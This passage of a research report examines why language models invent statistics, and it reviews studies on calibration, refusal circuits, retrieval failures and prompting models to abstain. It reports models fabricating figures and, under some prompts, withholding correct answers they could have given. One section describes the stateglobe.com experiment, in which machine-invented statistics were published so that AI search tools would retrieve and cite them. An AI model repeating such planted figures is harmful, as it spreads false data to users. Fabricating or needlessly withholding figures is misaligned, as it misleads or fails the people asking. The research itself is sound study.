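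3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 90% ranges and 500 questions, 0.9 × 501 is 450.9, so this is the 451st.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that value.

If the 451st value were 2 (an invented figure), a range of 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>5</sup> would become 10<sup>1</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup>. The method guarantees coverage of at least 90% on average if the new questions come from the same source as the 500. In FermiEval, it brought all three models' coverage close to the requested confidence and reduced the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

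The correction adds the same margin to every range, whether or not the model has learned the answer. It can make a set of ranges contain the true figures as often as claimed overall, but it doesn't help the model identify which figures it lacks.

Puzzles of this kind also differ from published statistics such as literacy rates, whose exact values a model may have read. Nobody has counted the pennies that would cover Pennsylvania, so a model has to reason from rough assumptions, and the official answer is itself an estimate.

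### Ranges for real statistics

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test with 400 questions about population statistics, using figures from personality surveys, two collections of health data and a set of job listings. One question asks what percentage of Germans score extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the answers from the underlying data and aimed for figures that no publication states directly, although some, such as how many Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, look like ordinary survey results.

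Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave ranges that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Between 9% and 44% of the ranges did, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 9.5%. More reasoning made the ranges somewhat wider relative to the estimates, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often. On American health data, the models' median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%, as if they fell back on a low percentage when they were unsure.

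Hobor and colleagues corrected these ranges with a version of conformal prediction that multiplies each range's width instead of adding a fixed margin. Each corrected range extends from the estimate by q times the original width in both directions, and q was typically between 2 and 5. If q is 3, a range of 62% to 66% around an estimate of 64% becomes 52% to 76%. Because the formula applies q on each side, the total width grows four to ten times, although they describe it as growing two to five times.

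Ranges that are far too narrow could still be informative. If every range were a sixth of its proper width, a reader could multiply the widths by six, and the widest ranges would still mark the figures the model was least certain about. Ranges are therefore useful for deciding when to abstain as long as they are wider where the model's errors are larger.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model can tell that it lacks a figure. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked older models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, to estimate 178 statistics and give a measure of uncertainty for each estimate. Many of the statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, combined several randomly chosen conditions, so a published figure is unlikely. Most models' estimates were no more accurate on average than a calculation from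 five random patients, companies or job listings. Greater stated uncertainty was a good sign of a larger error in the health data, but not a reliable one in the data on salaries and company finance.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 forecasts of figures that became known only after the models' training ended, such as the 2025 silver supply shortfall. The models could search older news articles first. No model's 90% ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Asking for a specific confidence level helped. GPT-5.4's ranges contained 75.3% of the true values when the prompt requested 90% ranges and 68.2% when it didn't specify a level.

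All the models gave relatively wider ranges where their relative errors were larger, which Qin and Andriushchenko take as a sign of some awareness of difficulty. Their measure exaggerates this awareness because it divides both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model gave the range 40 to 60 for every question. If the true value were 50, the relative width would be 0.4 and the relative error 0. If the true value were 5, the relative width would be 4 and the relative error 9. Both would rise together even though the range stayed the same.

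The latest models still give ranges that miss the true value too often. In *CausalDS* (2026), where models estimate the effect of one thing on another from supplied data, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value 46% of the time. That task requires analysis rather than recall, so the result is better evidence of how models state ranges than of whether they can tell what they have learned.

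Refusals in the study by Hobor and colleagues are a further hint that models can pick out hard questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions when it reasoned little, and its median error on the rest was 15.9%. When it reasoned at length, it answered every question and its median error rose to 20.9%. Hobor and colleagues conclude that it had answered the easier questions when it reasoned little. Most unusable replies in the study were refusals or requests for clarification, but DeepSeek's came from running out of space while reasoning, and some of Gemini's may have too.

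### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a set of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku favours declining to answer and is active by default. A feature here is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept. When a question concerns something the model knows well, features for known entities become active and suppress the refusal.

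Claude answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. To check that the "known answer" features cause this behaviour, Anthropic artificially activated them during the question about Batkin. Claude then replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The features for known entities can also wrongly suppress the refusal without any intervention. This may happen when Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Anthropic's researchers traced one such case, in which Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. When asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, Claude said it could not confidently name one.

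*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found a related signal that marks whether a model recognises an entity, such as a particular athlete. Strengthening the appropriate signal made models refuse questions about people they knew or invent details about people they did not know. The signal tracks recognition rather than accuracy. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that steering still worked on a fact that a small Google model got wrong by placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in Arabic.

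Questions about statistics seem well suited to cause a misfire. A model has read about Indiana and Medicaid many times, but may never have seen the figure for a particular state, group and year. If recognising "Indiana" is enough to suppress the refusal, the reply will start with a phrase such as "Indiana's limit is", which nearly commits the model to giving a number. Claude's unsupported limit of 218% for Indiana may have arisen this way, though nobody has traced how the model produced it. The mechanism would also lead a model to decline more often for an unknown district than for a famous city, even if it had learned neither figure.

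This remains an extrapolation, because Anthropic examined a few questions about people in one model from 2024 and acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

### Strengthening the signal to abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 3,000 questions included some that nobody can answer, some about a passage that lacks the answer, and some that require several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

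They first measured which way a model leaned before it had written a word:

margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

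To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and MLP layer, the two kinds of component that build up a model's output, an adjustable setting, where 1 leaves the component's output unchanged and 0 removes it. They adjusted the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the adjustment twice, once with constant pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. Most settings moved with the pressure. The components whose settings did not, typically about 5% of the total, make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that push the model towards answering tend to sit in earlier layers. Those that push it towards abstaining come later and often fail to overturn the lead that answering already has.

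Multiplying the output of the abstaining components by up to three made the models abstain more often, but not better at choosing when to abstain. The share of unanswerable questions they answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, while the share of answerable questions on which they abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. All ten models showed this trade-off. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the overall error rate would fall only from 30.8% to 30.6%.

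How the researchers selected these components may explain the poor trade-off. A dial stays near 0 under the push towards 1 if its component promotes answering more strongly on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. A component can meet that condition and still promote abstaining overall, but amplifying it would then increase abstention more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones.

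Even with much stronger amplification, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered levelled off well above zero. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so once one component outweighs everything else, multiplying it by 100 or by 1,000 gives the next layer practically the same input. By contrast, amplifying the components that favour answering almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions.

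Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from the components' activity whether a question was answerable. Its accuracy was 81.4%, 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the sign of the margin, and it would have abstained on only 12.7% of the answerable questions. On two question sets it had not been trained on, the improvement was 6.9 points. The models therefore contain information about answerability that they do not fully use, which supports the view that better incentives could reduce fabrication.

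The study covers only questions that no one can answer or that can't be answered from the supplied text. It leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. Most requests for obscure statistics are answerable, since the figure is in a ministry's report even if the model never learned it. A signal for "this question has no answer" might not appear for these requests.

### Names that nobody has used

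In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names to produce 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those with no match in a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply that supplied information about one of these counted as a hallucination.

Six widely used open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether something exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what its name means. A question about meaning presupposes that there is something to explain, and the models often accepted this, although they could recognise many of the same names as unknown when asked directly. A request for a literacy rate similarly presupposes that the rate is on record.

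Questions about dates most resemble requests for statistics, because the answer is a specific number. The table gives the share of replies that supplied information about invented events, places and works.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 31.7% | 37.8% | 40.3% |
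| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash invented dates much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but invented meanings about as often. Being asked for an exact value may make newer models more careful, although the very large differences between models suggest that training matters more than the type of question. Llama's low rates are less impressive because it also tends to abstain on things that exist. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% contained a false claim about something related.

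Jung and Gonen also asked about real things whose names appear at most 15 times in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject matter, the rate of abstention on invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate on these rare names, but at only 0.31 with the rate on common names. Models seem to treat a rare name much like one that does not exist. This should help them abstain when the place in a question is obscure, but it doesn't help when the question asks for an obscure figure about a well-known place such as Indiana.

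### A signal in the digits

For a familiar place, the most useful warning would be the model's uncertainty about the number itself. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found that Llama 2 7B computes something like this uncertainty before it writes any digit. They gave the model sequences of numbers to continue, sampled 100 continuations of each, and trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict the spread of the continuations. The predictions closely matched the measured spread. Like the Bank of England's probe for county statistics, this probe extracted information that cannot be read from a single written answer.

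Their prompts stopped where a number had to follow. An assistant decides whether to answer or abstain earlier, in the first words of its reply. Nobody appears to have measured whether the spread of possible digits is already available at that point, or whether it influences the decision. If it is available, rewards that penalise errors could teach a model to abstain when the spread is wide, and fabricated figures that change from one attempt to the next should become rarer.

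The spread of a model's answers also doesn't measure how far they are from the truth. A model that has firmly learned an outdated figure may give it with as little spread as a correct one. A warning based on spread could also miss fabricated figures that the model repeats, such as the unsupported Medicaid limits that Claude and GPT gave in both of Feng's attempts.

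## What search and databases change when a figure is hard to find

Search lets a model read a figure in a document instead of recalling it, but this does not always lead to a correct answer. In the usual arrangement, *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches the web or a collection of documents and copies the best-matching passages into the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from them. On LocalBench's numerical questions about American counties, the best model with search scored only about 15%.

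An answer based on search can be right only if some page holds the figure and the search finds that page. The page must also be genuine, be the right edition and use the right definition, and the model must copy the right number from it. Researchers have documented failures at each of these points.

### Asking for a figure with the source loaded

A user who already has the right report can skip the search and give the report to the model. Tebrake and colleagues tried this at the International Monetary Fund with well-known figures, the recent growth rates of the G7 group of large economies. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, they entered the same request 25 times, asking ChatGPT for a table of the rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*.

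| Setting | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| One conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages are presumably shares of individual values, because a share of ten whole tables could only be a multiple of 10%. A full table has 7 × 8 = 56 growth rates, so 34% would be about 190 correct values out of 560.

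Rarity is an unlikely explanation for such low scores, because newspapers and websites repeat these growth rates constantly, and GPT-4o recalled American GDP growth closely in the tests by Lopez-Lira and colleagues. A model with similarly close recall could still score badly here if the test required the exact decimal, since an answer of 2.7% would be wrong where the report has 2.8%. The IMF also revises its figures between issues, so some of the wrong values may have been copied correctly from an older issue.

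ChatGPT probably scored higher within one conversation because it could repeat its earlier tables, not because it improved with practice. Those ten requests were therefore closer to one attempt than to ten independent ones.

Loading the report should have helped most, because it removed the risk of finding the wrong page or issue. Five requests are too few to conclude that loading it made ChatGPT worse, but the answers were clearly still not accurate. ChatGPT may have misread the report's tables, or ignored the report and answered from memory, and the scores don't show which. Conversable Economist does not give the version of ChatGPT, so it is unclear how far the result applies to current models.

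Tebrake's (2025) slides, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, include an example in which a chatbot gave a wrong debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's October 2024 report has 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. Because the chatbot's number falls between them, someone who looked up both would not find it absurd. Tebrake's biggest fear is that people will use chatbots for official data because it is so easy, and will ignore the warnings because the results look plausible.

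### Official pages that disagree

Without the report itself, a search tool has to choose among pages that may all be official and still disagree. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) gives the individual answers from the British trial by Nellis and Furness. On 4 and 5 June 2025, they asked each tool how much Britain's GDP changed in each quarter of 1973, and they treated the Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures as correct. The table shows most of the answers, in percent.

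| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Google's search summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 3.7 or 13.2 |
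| Llama without search, first attempt | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

Nellis and Furness found at least two ONS pages with different numbers for what appears to be the same measure. The ONS seems to have revised the figures for the first two quarters sometime between 2018 and 2025. A House of Lords page has different numbers again. ChatGPT's answer differs from the current figures only in the two revised quarters, by a tenth of a point each time, so it may well be an accurate copy of an older release, which would make it outdated rather than fabricated.

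Research Live reports that Nellis blamed old pages for most of the errors, but old pages cannot explain all of them. Perplexity gave different numbers each time, which would be odd if it had copied them from a single outdated page. Llama ran offline, so it had no pages to copy from. In four attempts within one conversation, it put growth in the last quarter at 0.6%, −0.9%, 3.6% and 2.8%. Llama's figures look like ordinary closed-book fabrications.

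An answer can still be wrong after a search finds the right source. Google listed the correct ONS page first, but the summary above the results gave 9.6% for the first quarter and two different values for each of the last two quarters. The summary may have reported annual growth as quarterly growth, which would explain why the figures are so high.

The trial used a single question, and the tools have changed since. When Nellis and Furness returned in September 2025, Google's chatbot and search page agreed, which they had not done in June. But the question is still ambiguous. Nellis had thought GDP was a simple thing to ask for, but "there are lots of different GDPs". Similarly, Tebrake's slides list 20 possible sources and 11 possible measures for a request for growth and inflation in the G7 countries.

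### The right report but the wrong passage

Long reports create a similar problem within a single document. *AfriEconQA* (Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 4,138 questions from 204 World Bank reports on African economies. One question is how far monetary poverty in Burkina Faso is projected to fall from 2023 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2025. The projected fall, according to an October 2025 brief, is 2.6 percentage points by 2024 and another 3.3 points by 2025. A search for "poverty" and "Burkina Faso" can easily turn up a past value or a regional average instead of this projection, and either would look like a sensible answer.

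The researchers cut the reports into overlapping passages of 1,000 characters and ranked them in two ways for each question. BM25, a standard search formula, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. BGE-M3, a neural network, turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compares those, so it can match "poverty fell" with "fewer poor households". To combine the two rankings, the search gives each passage this score:

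score = 1/(60 + rank by words) + 1/(60 + rank by meaning)

A passage that ranks third for matching words and tenth for meaning scores 1/63 + 1/70, or 0.030. One that ranks first for matching words but fortieth for meaning scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026. The model receives the five passages with the highest scores.

The table gives the search results for the 826 questions that Ajayi and colleagues set aside for the main test.

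| What the search found | In first place | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| A passage from the right report | 84.0% | 95.9% |
| A passage with the supporting evidence | 32.6% | 49.8% |

For about 46 in every 100 questions, the search found the right report but missed the evidence in it. A link to that report under the answer would look reassuring, even though the model never received the sentence with the figure.

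But this did not make half of the answers wrong. The next table gives F1 scores on questions that ask for a single fact, often a number. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No text | Five passages from the search | Only the supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
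| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Search greatly raised every model's score, which is strong evidence that it helps with figures models do not remember. The scores are higher than expected from the 49.8%, probably in part because World Bank reports repeat the same figures, so a passage the researchers did not mark as evidence may still contain the answer. Three of the four models did better with the five passages than with the evidence alone. The evidence averages only 29 words and may leave out context these models needed.

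F1 also gives partial credit for wrong numbers. If the correct answer is "3.3 percentage points", the wrong answer "3.1 percentage points" scores 0.67 because it shares two of the three words. On the stricter measure, which requires a full match but allows numbers to be off by 1%, GPT-5.5 scored only 43% with search and 46% with the evidence. Those percentages cover all types of question, including lists and long explanations that are hard to match exactly. The true share of correct numbers must lie between the F1 and strict scores, but Ajayi and colleagues do not report it separately.

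A language model wrote the questions, but the answer key seems sound. Three people checked 200 of the answers against the original reports. By majority vote, they judged 95% of the answers they could settle to be correct.

### Fifty thousand pages of invented statistics

All of these tests assume the pages are genuine. In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt filled a new website, stateglobe.com, with statistics that a language model had made up, to see which bots would visit. Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, which sells services to businesses that want to appear in AI answers.

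*I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026), a post from the week of the launch, explains how Yesilyurt built the site. He combined 300 topics, mainly in digital marketing and web technology, with 200 countries to get 60,000 pairings, such as how Brazilian companies divide their search marketing budgets. For each pairing, a script prompted OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano for projections for 2026, and the model returned five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. The run took less than 30 minutes and cost under $10. Later accounts give about 50,000 pages, GPT-4.1 as the model and a cost of around $50, which may include 15,000 articles Yesilyurt added afterwards.

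Human visitors could read in a box on the home page that the site was an AI-generated experiment. Yesilyurt encoded the box's text so that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, couldn't read it. ChatGPT therefore had no explicit warning. But there was little reason to trust the pages, since their template had no place for a survey, a sample or a method.

OpenAI's crawler GPTBot, which gathers text for training models, arrived within minutes and made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. In one three-hour period, GPTBot made over 5,200 requests and Google's main crawler made 11. ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page while ChatGPT is answering someone, visited only once. To exclude impostors, Yesilyurt checked the addresses of visitors identifying as OpenAI's programs against the company's published list.

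Seven months later, the pages were almost invisible on Google, according to *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the experiment. Google had listed nearly all of them within a week, but two updates to its search engine then reduced their visibility. ChatGPT-User, by contrast, fetched pages from the site about 72,000 times in 30 days. Yesilyurt's own statistics also list more than 10,000 visits since March as coming from ChatGPT.

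Other people then repeated the numbers. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable*, the French translation of a first-person account, Yesilyurt (2026) reports finding them in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a research report from a Canadian community of influencers. More than 330 other websites, including Shopify's and DHL's, linked to the site. Yesilyurt calls this "citation laundering" because each new citation makes the numbers look better supported.

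The evidence for ChatGPT's part in this is incomplete. A fetch shows that ChatGPT opened a page, not that it repeated a number from it, and the Qatari note could have drawn on the site without ChatGPT's help. Cornelißen points out that the counts come from Yesilyurt's own tools, that outsiders cannot check them, and that the experiment did not examine Gemini, Perplexity or Google's AI summaries. Peec AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that publishing statistics gets a website cited, and its article about the experiment ends with advice on doing so.

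"Unverified" is a more accurate description of the numbers than Yesilyurt's, which is that every one is deliberately false. GPT-4.1 nano produced them as projections and nobody checked them, so a few may be close to the truth. Many of the combinations may have no genuine statistic for comparison.

That absence probably made the site more effective. When nobody has measured a figure, an invented page may be the only one that matches the question, whereas a well-known figure has hundreds of genuine pages about it. Southern (2026) reports a consistent result in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about an invented concept, which had no genuine pages about it, on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, while posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

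When ChatGPT repeats a number from stateglobe.com, a retrieved source supports the number, so ChatGPT is not fabricating in the strict sense. Another model fabricated the number earlier, when it wrote the page. If OpenAI trains on the pages that GPTBot collected, a future model could produce the same numbers without searching, and its training data would support them.

### Querying a database

A database of official statistics avoids many of these problems. It lists each figure under a specific place, year and measure, and nobody can add to it by publishing a website. The remaining difficulty is turning an ordinary question into the right query.

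Google's Data Commons collects more than 250 billion data points from sources such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, an early attempt to connect it to language models, tested two methods. In *retrieval interleaved generation*, the model writes its answer as usual, and a program then looks up each number:

1. A version of Google's open model Gemma, fine-tuned on about 400 examples, writes a short question in plain English next to every statistic in its answer.
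2. A program picks out the variable, the place and any operation such as a ranking or comparison, and fits them into a fixed template, such as "How many XX in YY".
3. Data Commons runs the query and returns a value, such as "37.5 years".
4. The reader sees this value and its source beside the model's own number.

The table compares the two numbers in the cases where Data Commons returned a value, for versions of Gemma with 7 and 27 billion parameters.

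| Result | 7 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons value correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own number correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| Number of statistics compared | 366 | 114 |

The database values were far more accurate than the models' own, but about four in ten were still not correct answers. When both values were wrong, the most common reason was that the lookup had returned a value for something related, often because Data Commons had no data for the closest match. A question for which the searched source holds no correct answer is a *coverage gap*. The reader would see an official number from an official source, which could be accurate but answered a different question.

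Data Commons often returned nothing. Radhakrishnan and colleagues state that only 23% to 24% of the models' questions got a response, but their counts imply higher rates of 46% for the smaller model (366 values from 793 questions) and 28% for the larger (114 from 407). The most common reason for getting no response was missing data, which accounted for 30% of the smaller model's questions and 37% of the larger model's. When Data Commons returns nothing, the reader sees only the model's own number, unless the program removes it.

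Their other method is a form of RAG. A fine-tuned model breaks the user's question into several simple ones, and Data Commons returns whole tables. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes an answer with the tables in its prompt. The prompts could be very long, averaging 38,000 tokens with a maximum of 348,000.

With the tables, about 99% of the numbers in Gemini's answers were accurate, compared with 39% of the 28 numbers it gave without them. The 99% measures whether Gemini copied numbers correctly from the table, not whether the table suited the question. It still shows that a model can copy figures reliably from a long prompt, so ChatGPT's 14% with the IMF report looks less like an unavoidable weakness. Only 72% to 76% of the conclusions Gemini drew from the numbers were accurate, and it sometimes omitted a country that belonged in a top five.

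But Gemini used statistics from the tables in only 24% or 29% of its answers to the 101 test questions, depending on which model had written the queries. It didn't use them in the rest mainly because data was missing or the queries were badly written. Coverage is also much thinner outside the United States, especially below the national level, so such a database is most likely to lack figures like a district's literacy rate.

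The project team did most of the evaluation itself, with a small set of questions. Outside raters compared the answers side by side, and their preferences are relevant to the argument that people reward guessing. They preferred the 7-billion-parameter system's answers to the ordinary model's 62% of the time, although only 4.9% of the system's own checked numbers were right. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observe that the raters seemed to prefer answers with statistics.

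### StatGPT

The IMF's StatGPT leaves the model even less room to supply a number. In Tebrake's words, the idea is to use AI to "generate a query that can be executed against a structured dataset". For the growth rates that ChatGPT got wrong, a simplified query might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Dataset | *World Economic Outlook*, latest issue |
| Country | France |
| Measure | Real GDP, annual growth in percent |
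| Years | 2018 to 2025 |

The model chooses the entries in the right-hand column, and the database supplies the eight growth rates. StatGPT writes its queries in SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistical data, so it can send the same kind of query to any agency that supports the standard. Tebrake and colleagues promise the exact published figure "every time".

Even if that promise holds for the lookup, the answer can be wrong in two ways. In the Market Research Society's description, a language model writes the final reply from the retrieved data, so it could miscopy a number, although Google's results suggest this would be rare. Choosing the wrong series is a more serious risk. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the IMF paper, warns that poor descriptions of the data can lead even a well-designed system to the wrong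 series, unit or period. A system might, for example, treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find. The result would be a real figure under the wrong label, like many of the wrong Medicaid limits that Feng examined.

A reader can catch a wrong database query more easily than a fabricated figure. The query records which dataset, measure and year the system chose, so someone who wanted net debt can see that the number is for gross debt. A number that a model produces from its parameters has no such record.

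StatGPT cannot retrieve figures that are missing from the databases it queries. In mid-2025 it covered mainly data from international organisations and was not connected to the two British services that offer UK statistics in SDMX. Nellis and Furness recommended connecting StatGPT to them, but they had seen only demonstrations of it and called for tests. Tebrake and colleagues want statistical agencies to open their databases to such queries and describe their data more fully. This would help with figures that exist only in a database, but not with figures published only as PDF tables.

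According to Conversable Economist, the IMF paper suggests that people using an ordinary chatbot ask first about the subject in general, then about a particular dataset, and only then for the figure.

### When the retrieved text lacks the figure

A database that returns nothing prevents fabrication only if the model tells the user that it found nothing. Similarly, when a search finds pages on the right subject without the figure, the model has to say that the figure is missing. The results for Li and Liu's fine-tuned models and for the search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* show that whether models then decline or invent a figure depends heavily on how developers have trained them.

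In the British trial, whether a tool answered had little to do with what it had found. Claude gave no answer although it had the right sources, and ChatGPT refused on its second attempt after coming very close to the right figure on its first. Perplexity answered every time, but with different numbers and no good basis for them.

Retrieving related text that lacks the figure might make fabrication more likely. Anthropic found that familiar names can suppress Claude's default refusal. A page with district X's population and number of schools, but not its literacy rate, could have a similar effect by making the district look familiar. Google found that Gemini gave statistics in more of its answers when it had tables. This is compatible with the idea, but the tables usually contained the figures Gemini gave, so a test would need relevant pages that lack the answer.

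AfriEconQA does not currently measure whether models abstain, because every question has an answer somewhere in its reports. Researchers could change that by deleting every passage that states the correct figure, leaving in the near misses for other years and countries, and asking the questions again. Any number a model then gave as the answer would be wrong or a lucky guess. Comparing that number with the retrieved passages would show whether the model had taken a real figure from the wrong year or country, or had fabricated one.

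## Ways to make a model say that a statistic is unavailable

Developers can instruct a model to decline, train it to decline, or check its figures before a reader sees them. Nearly all tests of these methods use trivia, exam questions or mathematics, so they give only indirect evidence of how well the methods work for statistics. Proof-Carrying Numbers, a World Bank method for figures drawn from any structured data, comes with a demonstration on an official statistic but no measurement of how well it works.

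### Asking the model to decline

The easiest method is to tell the model in the prompt to abstain when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested this on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions. Ten questions came with a text that contained the answer. For the other 40, the correct response was to abstain, for example because the text lacked the answer or quoted two sources that contradicted each other.

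Hintsanen also built a gate, a program that blocks weakly supported answers. It computes a support deficit:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three attempts that agree, P is how closely the answer matches the model's answer to a rephrased question, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

The table gives the share of the 50 questions on which each model gave an unsupported or wrong answer.

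| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

For the two stronger models, the instruction did as well by itself as with the gate, and for GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate prevented only one more bad answer in 50. Hintsanen nevertheless concludes that neither the instruction nor the gate is enough alone, and reports that combining them takes about 22 model calls per question. The instruction also made each of the two stronger models decline one of the ten answerable questions, but ten is too few to estimate how often this would happen.

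The gate did worst when sources contradicted each other, letting through unsupported answers from the two stronger models on seven out of ten questions. If all three attempts agree (A = 1), the rephrased question gets a similar answer (P = 0.5) and the text contains some of the words (C = 0.3), S is 0.4 and the answer passes. The same could happen with Britain's GDP in 1973, for which official pages give different figures.

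In a second test, Hintsanen asked 100 questions without any supporting text. With the instruction, GPT-4o declined to answer all 100. Hintsanen counted any answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, so the result shows only that GPT-4o followed the instruction. A model that followed it as strictly when answering from memory would also withhold the American unemployment rate, which GPT-4o recalls almost exactly.

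Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in *I-CALM* by asking for a best guess after every abstention. Their questions came from PopQA, a trivia collection with many obscure facts, and all had known answers. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions for GPT-5 mini, calculated from the published rates.

| Prompt or method | Right, shown | Wrong, shown | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
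|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 0 | 3 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 8 | 35 |

Letting the models decline removed most of the wrong answers, but GPT-5 mini then withheld more right answers than it gave. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%.

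I-CALM asks the model for its confidence, tells it the score for each outcome and adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention scored 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 70%. For GPT-5 mini, showing the same number of answers, chosen by highest stated confidence, worked slightly better than I-CALM, but I-CALM did better on the other two models.

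The models do not seem to use the stated payoffs to calculate whether to answer. The payoffs probably work more as a hint to be cautious. Without the five principles, about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. That share stayed about the same when the penalty rose from 1 point to 100, even though answering was then worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence. It fell to 28.5% when the reward for abstaining rose to 40 points, although the model should then have declined every question.

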